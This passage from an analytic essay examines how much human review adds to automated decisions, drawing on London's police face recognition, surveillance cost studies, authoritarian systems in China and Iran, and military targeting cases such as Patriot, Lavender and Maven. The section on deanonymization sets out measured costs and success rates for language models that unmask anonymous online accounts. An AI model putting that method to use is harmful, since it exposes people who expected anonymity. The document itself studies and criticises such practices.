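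The Metropolitan Police's figures are limited evidence of how well its officers review alerts. The software wrongly flagged ten people, and officers did not stop four of them. If officers noticed the mistake in all four cases, they caught 40 percent of the errors, but they may instead have been busy or lost sight of someone. The force's summary also omits how many correct alerts officers dismissed, which is needed to judge whether their review made identification more accurate.

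### Wrongful stops and arrests

According to the force, officers spoke to the other six people for less than five minutes each and arrested nobody because of a false alert. Shaun Thompson had a worse experience in February 2024, before the period these figures cover. South West Londoner reports that the software wrongly identified him as a suspect and that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents. He later told the BBC that the stop was "intimidating" and "aggressive" (*'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, 2025). In April 2026 the High Court rejected his challenge to the force's use of the technology.

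In this case, the officers had the kind of independent evidence that should make human review valuable, but they gave it too little weight. Robert Williams was wrongfully arrested after software matched him to a poor surveillance picture. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* attributes wrongful arrests like his both to bad matches and to people who failed to follow effective procedures.

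People can make the same mistake without software. White describes the case of Steve Talley, whom American police arrested in 2014 after a series of bank robberies. His estranged former wife had wrongly identified him in security footage, and an FBI facial examiner later agreed with her. Talley was badly injured during the arrest, spent almost two months in maximum security detention, lost his job and was homeless for a time.

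These cases prove that human reviewers, including experts, can miss errors. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because when an officer rejects a bad match, no one is harmed and the news doesn't report it.

### Results by ethnicity

Eight of the ten people whom the Metropolitan Police's software wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were black, the BBC reports. Big Brother Watch called this disturbing. The force replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant.

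Ten cases are few, but a split this uneven can still be informative, depending on who walked past the cameras. If half of those people were black and the software treated everyone alike, at least eight of ten false alerts would involve black people about 5 percent of the time. If 30 percent were black, this would happen less than 0.2 percent of the time. The force would need to publish an estimate of the black share of passers-by, along with its calculation, before anyone could check its claim.

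The National Physical Laboratory found that the threshold affects fairness as well as accuracy. At a threshold of 55, the Corsight software recognised 94 percent of listed black men and 86 percent of listed white men, a difference that could be due to chance. False alerts were too rare to compare between groups. At 50, the rate of false alerts differed significantly between groups and exceeded one in 1,000 for the worst-affected group, so the laboratory judged the system not equitable at that setting. The Metropolitan Police use NEC software instead, so these results neither confirm nor refute the force's claim.

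The make-up of the watchlist can also affect who is misidentified. Howard and colleagues note that algorithms are more likely to confuse people of the same gender, age and race. If a group is overrepresented on the watchlist, its innocent members have more people to be mistaken for, even if the software is equally good with every face. Reviewers could reduce this imbalance, but they could also add to it, because people are often worse at telling apart faces from a group they have less experience with. The laboratory's evaluation did not include review by officers, so its results do not show which happens.

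### A test in the street

To find out whether officers improve on the software, a police force would have to test both under working conditions. It could recruit several hundred volunteers, put some on a watchlist and send them all past the cameras among the public, as in the 2022 trials. Unlisted volunteers who resembled someone on the watchlist would help to produce false alerts.

The force would also need to lower the threshold during the test to generate enough false alerts. If officers catch near 60 percent of false alerts, measuring that share to within five percentage points requires about 370 of them. London gets ten a year, so collecting that many at the current threshold would take 37 years. But officers might begin to expect false alerts if they saw too many, so the test would have to run over many ordinary shifts, with officers unaware of which alerts belonged to it.

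For each alert, the force could compare three decisions. In the first, the software alone would decide, and everyone who scored above the threshold would be stopped. In the second, an officer would see the alert and accept or reject it, as happens now. In the third, another officer would compare the two pictures and rate the match before seeing the software's result, and a computer would average that rating with the software's score. Since the researchers would know who every volunteer was, they could count the errors in each case without detaining anyone. They could also count the listed volunteers whom the cameras missed. They should publish the results by ethnicity and record how long each decision took.

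The comparison would also have to include a higher threshold with no reviewer. If officers remove more false alerts than the higher threshold does for the same number of lost matches, human review makes identification more accurate. If they remove fewer, the force would identify people more accurately by raising the threshold instead, and would need other reasons to keep an officer, such as discretion over what to do next and accountability for the stop.

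## How far has the cost of labour limited surveillance?

London's police could scan more than three million faces in a year because software compared each one with a watchlist. At one second per comparison, checking that many faces by hand against a list of 10,000 people would take 8.7 million hours, or a year's work for more than 3,000 officers. Some people see the need for staff as a structural limit on surveillance and believe that the expense of staff has protected the public more than the law has.

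Surveillance involves collection, analysis (which here includes both flagging and review) and follow-up, such as a stop, a fine or an arrest. The cost of one step can collapse while another stays expensive, so how much protection the cost of labour gave, and how much remains, depends on the step.

### Cost in place of law

Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, starts from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's idea that a person has a right when others have a duty not to do something to them. Surden points out that a physical or technical obstacle can stop people as reliably as a legal duty. If society relies on the obstacle instead of passing a law, people have something very like a right.

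Some obstacles to surveillance are deliberate, such as fences. Others, which Surden calls latent structural constraints, are by-products of the technology of the time. Passers-by cannot see into a closed bag from across the street, so no legislature has needed to forbid them from looking. Similarly, people have long stayed anonymous because scattered records took effort to find and combine.

A new device can suddenly remove the protection that labour costs provide against surveillance. Legislators may not notice in time, because they never decided to provide that protection.

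Surden also admits that structural constraints are crude, since they block harmless and useful conduct along with the harmful kind. The expense of tailing people protects a kidnapper as well as a dissident. He therefore suggests that a law replacing a lost constraint should aim more precisely at the conduct people object to. A fall in the cost of surveillance is not harmful in itself, since the harm depends on whom the police follow with the money they save.

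### The price of following a car

The US Supreme Court considered a case of this kind in *United States v. Jones* (2012). Police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and monitored its movements on public roads for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, but they gave different reasons. In the majority opinion, Antonin Scalia reasoned that it was a search because police had attached a device to the man's property to gather information. According to SCOTUSblog, no justice thought the intrusion into the car was a search by itself.

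Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, relied on the length of the tracking. He argued that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car for four weeks would have required a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important investigation. Sonia Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion but agreed with Alito about long-term tracking, so five justices thought it could violate privacy in most investigations. Alito gave no figures, and did not say when tracking became too long, except that it had done so before four weeks.

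In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated that an FBI agent costs $50 an hour, including benefits and extra pay for long hours. They assumed that following a car unnoticed takes five cars with one agent in each, enough to cover every direction the suspect might take and send a car ahead. With $5 an hour to run each car, the team costs $275 an hour. A GPS tracker needs two agents for an hour to install it, two for an hour to remove it, and a subscription of about $40 a month.

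| Method | One day | 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars, covert | $6,600 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $2,720 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $240 | $240 |
| Location data from the phone company | $30 to $125 | $30 to $2,800 |

Over 28 days, the five cars cost 770 times as much as the tracker. Nearly all of the difference is labour, since the cars take 3,360 hours of agents' time and the tracker takes four. The beeper, a transmitter that agents follow from a car a few miles behind, saves much less because two people still have to stay on duty the whole time.

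Bankston and Soltani propose a rule for courts based on these costs. If a new technique cuts the cost of the same surveillance to a tenth or less, using it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy and the Fourth Amendment applies. The rule explains why the Supreme Court allowed the police to track beepers on public roads in the 1980s but objected to GPS in *Jones*. It also covers any technique for tracking a whole population, because the cost per person falls towards zero as the number of people grows.

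Bankston and Soltani admit that a factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. Their choice of baseline is a more serious problem. They would compare GPS with the previous generation of technology, the beeper. If courts always did this, two successive inventions that each cut the cost to a ninth would together make surveillance 81 times cheaper without triggering the rule. The Supreme Court also once criticised an argument that treated police efficiency as unconstitutional. Bankston and Soltani answer that they welcome efficiency and object only to a radical increase in police power without new legal limits.

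Richard Posner argued in 2005 that a computer's search of data cannot invade privacy, but as a judge in a 2007 GPS case he wrote that technology was making possible an amount of surveillance that had once been too expensive. He thought it was too early to rule that tracking every vehicle would be constitutional merely because it was an efficient alternative to hiring ten million more police officers.

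### What the courts put in its place

American courts have since protected some of the privacy that people used to have because surveillance was expensive. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court decided that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's location records from a phone company. On 29 June 2026, in *United States v. Chatrie*, it extended this rule to about two hours of location data from Google.

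NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) describes the case. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant for data on phones that had been within 150 metres of the building. Google narrowed the data in several steps and gave police three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that obtaining the data was a search, and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable.

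The police had no suspect when they asked Google for the data. To get the same information from agents, they would have needed to follow everyone in the neighbourhood from before the robbery, so the saving was far larger than in *Jones*. The cost argument would support the losing side if the police had only needed to follow one man for two hours, which has always been affordable, at about $550 on Bankston and Soltani's figures. Alito dissented partly because the period was so short, but the U.S. Supreme Court replied, quoting *Jones*, that even short monitoring can reveal a great deal about someone's family, politics and religion.

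A warrant requirement makes each search harder to obtain, but it does not make searches rare. Police used warrants to search Google's database of users' location history thousands of times a year. Google has since stopped keeping this data on its servers and leaves it on users' phones, so the same kind of warrant would now produce nothing. This is a structural constraint in Surden's sense, though here it was created deliberately. It applies only to Google, and many other apps still collect their users' locations, according to NC Criminal Law.

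### The cost of understanding what people say

Bankston and Soltani counted the cost of acquiring location data but not the cost of reviewing it. This understates the cost of the tracker relative to the cars, because five agents in cars see whom the suspect meets and what he carries, while the tracker produces a list of positions that somebody has to interpret. If an analyst spent an hour a day on the list, at the same $50, the GPS operation would cost $1,640 instead of $240. The cars would still cost about 113 times as much, but analysis would make up 85 percent of the GPS total.

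Conversations cost much more to analyse. Schneier (2023), in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, distinguishes surveillance from spying. A private detective hired for surveillance reports where someone went, whom they talked to and what they bought, while one hired to spy plants a bug and reports what they said. Phones, payment cards and apps made surveillance cheap by recording this information automatically. Spying stayed expensive because a person still had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them. If 10,000 people each spend two hours a day on the phone, listening to it all once takes 2,500 people working eight-hour shifts.

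Governments could already search messages for forbidden words, but Schneier considers this coarse and easy to evade. A language model can summarise a meeting, sort millions of conversations by topic, and answer questions such as who is planning to attend a protest. He accepts that these programs miss things and make mistakes, as human listeners do, but argues that an agency can run as many copies as it can afford. It can also save everything and ask later about people who did not interest it at the time.

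In 2023, the automation of surveillance work that required human analysts was mostly a forecast. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, an essay published on Schneier's website in July 2026, describes it as having already happened, but gives no figures for how much of the work agencies have handed over or how well the software does it.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Researchers have measured the cost of one kind of analysis, identifying the person behind an anonymous account. An investigator could often do this from details people let slip about their jobs, cities and hobbies, but it might take hours, so few people were worth the effort.

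Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether a language model with access to the web could do the same. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, where people use their real names. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked the model to work out who each person was. It identified 226 of them (67 percent) correctly and 25 wrongly, and usually gave no answer for the rest, so 90 percent of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The hourly cost Bankston and Soltani used for an FBI agent would pay for at least 12 attempts.

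The people in this test were easier to find than most because they had chosen to link their accounts to their real names, so they had little reason to be careful about what else they wrote. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the share of people identified may be too high, but they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still hold for ordinary accounts. Even if it does, precision could fall. If the program had made the same 25 wrong guesses but correctly identified only 10 percent of the users, or 34 people, only 58 percent of its answers would have been correct.

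In a harder test, the researchers tried to match 9,781 Reddit users' posts in a large film forum to their posts in several smaller ones, using only what they had said about films. At 90 percent precision, they matched 8.5 percent of users overall, 3.1 percent of those who had mentioned just one film in both places, and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. People who write little are still fairly hard to identify, but that may not be true of people who have written for years under the same name.

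Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, studied people who had not revealed their names. Anthropic, an AI company, had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI. Li matched six of the 24 interviews that mentioned published work to specific publications. Some of these were theses with one author, which made the scientist's identity certain. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. The success rate was much lower than on Hacker News, but it is probably closer to what an agency would get with people who expected some anonymity.

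Both studies needed a person to check the matches. Li checked the seven that the program rated as very high confidence and rejected one. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of the same scientists' interviews, checked the 11 names the program produced, and found that two did not fit.

That checking becomes the main expense at scale. Suppose an agency ran the program on 100,000 accounts and got the same results as on Hacker News. It would pay between $100,000 and $400,000 and receive about 74,000 names, of which some 7,400 would be wrong. If an officer then spent two hours confirming each name, at $50 an hour, the checking would cost $7.4 million and occupy 57 officers for a year. The agency could save that money by skipping the checks, but it would then risk accusing the 7,400 innocent people.

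A government that can order a forum to hand over a user's details may not need the program. The fall in cost matters more when the account is on a foreign website, when an agency would otherwise have to persuade a judge, or when a private person wants to expose someone.

### East Germany and Xinjiang

Expensive labour does not prevent mass surveillance if a government is willing to pay for it. In 1989 East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time employees, and historians usually put the number of its informers at between 170,000 and 190,000. In a country of about 16.4 million people, that was one employee for every 180 people, or roughly one employee or informer for every 60. Informers reported alongside their ordinary jobs, so the second ratio overstates the hours involved, but few governments have used so many people to watch their own citizens. At one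 for every 60 people, China would need about 23 million employees and informers.

The Stasi used people for every step, from watching neighbours and opening letters to writing reports, reading them and making arrests. In Xinjiang, in western China, the authorities use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues) describes it as combining data from cameras, wireless networks and police checkpoints to flag people whose behaviour it classes as risky. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that officials then investigated the people the system flagged.

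Software therefore took over much of the collection and the first stage of analysis, while people still did the visiting, questioning and detaining. Xinjiang did not necessarily need fewer security staff per head than East Germany, because checkpoints need staff and a system that produces more names creates more work for the officials who follow them up. Cheaper analysis may have led the authorities to pursue more people rather than employ fewer staff.

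Cameras alone would have been of limited use. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* reports that China has over 600 million surveillance cameras. If one person could watch 20 at once, monitoring all of them 24 hours a day in three shifts would take 90 million people. Before software could recognise faces, most cameras were useful only after a crime, when the police knew which recording to look at.

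The same essay describes a case in which even the follow-up needed no officer. Lao Duan had lost his job and failed to repay several loans, and the authorities had blacklisted him. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at a major junction, and a large electronic billboard displayed his face, name and identity number with a message calling him untrustworthy. A government can fully automate this kind of punishment, as it can fines and the freezing of bank accounts, but it still needs people to make an arrest.

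The best-known statistical study of whether face recognition helps to control protest is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. It combines records of Chinese government contracts for the technology with data on local unrest. Local governments bought more face recognition after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of places with and without cameras, because it accounts for the effect of unrest on purchases. But it does not show which step of surveillance the purchases made cheaper. Police may have found organisers faster, or people may have stayed at home because they thought the cameras would recognise them. In the second case, the government gained control without analysing or following up anything.

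### Backlash and blind spots

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, *Journal of Democracy*, 2026) argues that software cannot give dictators the control they hope for. Real opponents are rare, so if officials set a low threshold for flagging people, most of those they punish will be innocent. The innocent then become angry and learn that obedience does not protect them. If officials set a high threshold, they miss real opponents.

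Better software does not end the problem, in their view, because people change their behaviour once they know what it detects. They use coded language, leave their phones at home or move to private chats, and the software's training data goes out of date. Officials also distort the data, since those at the local level have reason to hide incidents when their superiors want stability and to invent them when their superiors want vigilance.

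In Anastasopoulos and Lian's account, labour still limits surveillance, but at the end of the process, when people have to verify the alerts, instead of at the beginning. The alerts pile up, analysts spend their time sorting them, and the agency loses the speed and scale for which it bought the system. If the agency removes the analysts, even a small error rate produces thousands of wrongful punishments across a country.

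Their main example is China's Covid health code, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status and could stop them from travelling or leaving home. Some people got a red code and went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. Protests broke out in several cities in November 2022, and on 7 December the government abruptly relaxed its rules. They call this kind of swing "threshold whiplash". But the protesters were also angry about lockdowns, which confined people regardless of their code, so the episode is weak evidence that false alerts caused the backlash.

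Iran supports their case better. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed cameras to detect women with uncovered hair, but many women kept defying the rule. In January 2026 millions of people demonstrated across all 31 provinces. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The cameras had not deterred the protesters, and the outcome still depended on armed men's willingness to obey.

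Another of their examples suggests the opposite. In 2022 a banking scandal in Henan province left depositors trying to recover their money, and local officials reportedly turned their health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. The officials already knew whom they wanted to stop, so they did not need to predict anything, nor did they need police to detain each depositor. This use of the codes embarrassed the government once people found out, but it shows how little labour follow-up takes when a state controls something digital that everyone needs.

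Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is useful for recognising known people, filtering content with predictable features and sorting leads for human analysts. Their argument is about searching a whole population for unknown opponents. The London figures fit this distinction, because the software there matched faces to a list and produced very few false alerts. A government that has a list of organisers can therefore avoid much of the dilemma, and the deanonymization studies suggest that making such a list from public writing is getting cheaper.

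The dilemma also depends on mistakes harming the government that makes them. A ruler who can survive the anger of wrongly accused people may choose a low threshold. Better software would not remove the trade-off, but it could reduce both kinds of error, so that the same amount of repression provoked less resistance.

### Finding the bottleneck

An agency can act on only as many people as its slowest step can handle. Suppose it can collect data on a million people a month and analyse 50,000 of them, but has only enough officers to follow up 2,000. Doubling the number of cameras or analysts would not increase the number of people it pursues. Better analysis could still make the agency more dangerous by helping it choose the 2,000 people whose arrest would most weaken the opposition.

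The labour cost of collecting location data has almost disappeared. The cost of analysing speech and writing appears to be falling quickly, but the evidence comes from researchers' tests, and agencies do not publish comparable figures. Finding out whether follow-up is now what limits surveillance most would require the agencies' internal records.

The most useful records would divide staff hours between collection, analysis and follow-up, and show what happens to each case. A large store of recordings that neither people nor software had examined would suggest that analysis is the bottleneck. A growing queue of confirmed alerts waiting for an officer would suggest follow-up, and idle officers with no alerts to act on would suggest collection. The records would also need to include the reason whenever an agency took no action. In Tooting, for example, officers let most correct alerts pass,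 perhaps because there were too few officers or because they saw no need to act.

Changes over time would be better evidence still. If police forces adopted language models for analysis in different years, researchers could compare each force before and after adoption with forces that had not yet adopted them. They would measure the number of people investigated, the number punished and the number of staff in each kind of job. If alerts rose but punishments did not, follow-up was limiting punishments. If both rose while staff numbers stayed the same, the cost of analysis had been limiting how many people were punished. Researchers would need to count automatic penalties separately, since these can rise without more officers.

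Researchers cannot expect such records from authoritarian governments, but they can look at public contracts and job advertisements. A region that bought analysis software and then recruited many more police probably ran short of people to follow up the results. If it bought the software and then recruited fewer police, the software may have replaced some officers, or the government may have moved to punishments that need no police.

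## What does human approval amount to in military targeting?

Researchers cannot test how people review airstrikes the way they test face recognition, so the evidence comes from accident inquiries, leaks, exercises and experiments on members of the public. The accident inquiries are the most reliable because investigators had access to recorded data and statements from the crews.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

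The Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

A Patriot's radar tracks objects and its computer classifies them. Operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each launch, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the human on the loop. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the manufacturer, Raytheon, has nonetheless described this override as "man-in-the-loop". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Patriot among several weapons that for decades have been able to fire without a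 separate trigger pull.

On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The system sent a coded signal to check whether the object was friendly and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. They hit the Tornado and killed its pilot and navigator.

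The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. It traced the accident to a series of faults that the crew could not see:

- The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, so it was broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land.
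- The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably because it lost power, and the airmen did not know.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

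The army had also trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. An American investigation found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

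The crew's approval added very little protection, because nearly everything they knew came from the machine they were supposed to be checking. A second operator looking at the same symbol would probably have fired too, but a call to someone who could see the coalition's flights might have saved the Tornado.

### An order to get ready

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, led the army's study of the human side of the shootdowns. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes how the army tried to prevent another accident after the loss of the Tornado. Commanders kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look.

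Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor picked up a US Navy F/A-18 on its radar and destroyed it.

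A log might have recorded this launch as approved because a human decision preceded it, but the officer did not know he was approving anything. An army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the army had trained them to do. His account fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, though the officer had the power to stop the missile.

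The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and almost certainly stopped every one. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The Patriots almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile, with one shootdown for every 20,500 sorties. But because aircraft so outnumbered missiles, the two shootdowns were still two of only 11 engagements by Hawley's count, which is a precision of 82 percent.

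The board concluded that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control. Hawley accepts that a mass attack could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot, but he doubts that someone can supervise an automatic system for hours and then step in at the right moment. An army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". US rules required "positive human control", but Hawley says that nobody had clearly defined it, and that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

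Hawley had warned of these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. After 2003 the army began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, but it did not lengthen their training much. He reports that crews still made similar mistakes in tests whenever events departed from the script. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the army's use of Patriot with the navy's use of Aegis to show that organisations can use similar technology very differently. The quality of human review therefore depends on training and procedure as well as software.

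After the second accident, the air force barred Patriot crews from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that this approval would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile, but luckily Iraq fired no more. The new rule might have protected aircraft but left troops exposed.

### Lavender

The Patriot crews had little time to decide because something seemed to be flying at them, but an officer approving an attack on a man asleep at home usually has more. The most detailed allegations about how armed forces use that time concern an Israeli system called Lavender.

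+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published jointly with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war that began in October 2023 and had worked directly with AI targeting. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their account.

According to these officers, Lavender gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. Four of the officers said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. Lavender proposed people to attack, whereas the Gospel proposes buildings. The army often bombed the people Lavender proposed in their family homes.

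In earlier wars, officers used a long procedure to confirm that a target was a senior militant and to find out where he lived. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, citing the Guardian, says that several people discussed a target and a legal adviser signed off. About two weeks into the new war, staff checked several hundred of the targets Lavender had generated by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allegedly allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

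The figure of 20 seconds comes from one senior officer, whom the magazine calls B. He said he spent about that long on each junior target, dozens of times a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said he checked only that the target was a man, often by listening to a recording of the target's voice. The armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake.

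The check could catch some errors and would hardly ever reject a real militant, so it probably improved the list slightly. But it could not protect a man who shared a militant's name or had been given that militant's old phone. The officers said Lavender also flagged police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives.

Some of them defended the system. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is close to Arkin's argument for robots. Another said a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time and that in war one had to accept the risk of attacking the wrong person.

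### The army's denial

The Israeli army rejects the central claims in a statement printed in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It says that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. Under its directives, analysts must examine each target independently, and commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm in each strike. The army also rejects outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

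The army and the officers disagree about what the software does, but less directly about how well people reviewed its output. The army mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they say happened. An analyst who spent 20 seconds on a target might have broken the rule, or a superior might have accepted 20 seconds as the examination the rule required.

The magazine has evidence about the software besides the six officers. It obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that compares people with known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold. He said the army had used it in 2021. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no such system exists, unless the army has since stopped using it or objects only to the word "identifies". But the lecturer also stressed that people make the final decisions,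 and the lecture does not show how carefully they made them in 2023.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot establish how true the reports are without full access to the army's systems, although it suggests that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The allegation that reviews were short is serious and comes from people in a position to know, but nobody has confirmed it from records.

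### Twenty seconds or an hour

If the reported figures are right, they allow a rough estimate of how much reviewer time better review would have taken. The table assumes that reviewers examined all 37,000 people once over six weeks, working eight hours every day.

| Time per person | Total hours | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | fewer than one |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 | about 9 |
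| 1 hour | 37,000 | about 110 |

At 20 seconds per person, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in less than a month of full shifts. At an hour per person, the army would have needed about 110 analysts, which is a lot of skilled people in wartime but not impossible for a large army. The old procedure may have taken much longer than an hour per person. If it took a full working day, the army would have needed about 880 reviewers.

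If 10 percent of the list was wrong, it contained about 3,700 people who did not belong on it. If analysts had spent an hour reviewing each name and caught 60 percent of those errors, they would have removed 2,220 people, which works out to about 17 hours of work for each person removed. The officer who said a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time overlooked the people on the list who were not militants. Finding each of them would have justified far more than 17 hours of work, provided that analysts could detect the errors.

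The 90 percent figure is uncertain. If staff checked 300 names, the true error rate could be between about 7 and 13 percent because of chance alone. B. also said that officers attacked people with lower scores on days when targets ran out, which would normally produce a higher error rate than the sample's. And staff checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which is a looser test than whether they were lawful targets. One source said that the developers had included civil defence workers in the training data.

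A careful identity check also would not settle how many other people an attack is allowed to kill. Two of the officers said that early in the war the army allowed attacks expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, which the army disputes. If the officers are right, a person made the most important decision, but only once for thousands of attacks. Sometimes the bomb hit a house after the target had left, because nobody had checked again just before the strike.

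Critics quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argue that the purpose of automated targeting systems is "target expansion, not refinement". A book that +972 Magazine attributes to the commander of Israel's main signals intelligence unit describes a "human bottleneck" in both finding targets and approving them. If software speeds up only the finding, more targets will be left waiting for approval.

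### Maven

The United States has a comparable system, the Maven Smart System, which combines images and other intelligence on one screen and helps staff pass targets to the units that will attack them. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to have software find objects in drone video.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a CSET study by Emelia Probasco, examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in a series of exercises. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people could match the artillery targeting of the best comparable American operation, which took place during the invasion of Iraq and needed more than 2,000 people. But the study compares exercises with a war, and it measures efficiency, not how many of the targets were correct. The additional people in the Iraq operation were also not necessarily all checking targets. Many were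 probably moving information between systems that could not share it.

Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) reported that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time and less than 30 percent in snow. An officer estimated that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. He would therefore spend 45 seconds on each target instead of two minutes, even though Maven was worse than soldiers at recognising tanks. That might be enough time for a final approval if other staff had already checked the identification, but probably not if they relied on him to check it.

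These accuracy figures are more than two years old, and recognition software has improved a great deal since then, so fewer errors may now reach the officer.

The Pentagon has expanded its spending on AI. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, report a request of about $1.8 billion for AI in the 2025 financial year and a $13.4 billion portfolio for autonomy and AI in 2026, though the two figures may not cover the same things. They traced an imagined AI programme through the department's rules for buying software and found the requirements for human oversight scattered across supplementary documents. Each programme office has to interpret these requirements itself, so one system might require an officer to open the evidence before approving a target, while another might only require the officer to press a button.

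### Iran in 2026

American forces used AI tools in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, confirmed this publicly and said that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot. The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that Maven had proposed hundreds of targets with the help of Claude, a language model from Anthropic. Anthropic was then in dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its technology. It has not been established how long officers spent on the AI's proposals or how many they rejected.

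On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed a girls' school in Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 160 people, most of them children. In March The New York Times reported that a preliminary American military inquiry had found US forces responsible and had blamed outdated information, because the school's site had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base. The reported findings did not establish that software had chosen the school, though some commentators attributed the strike to AI.

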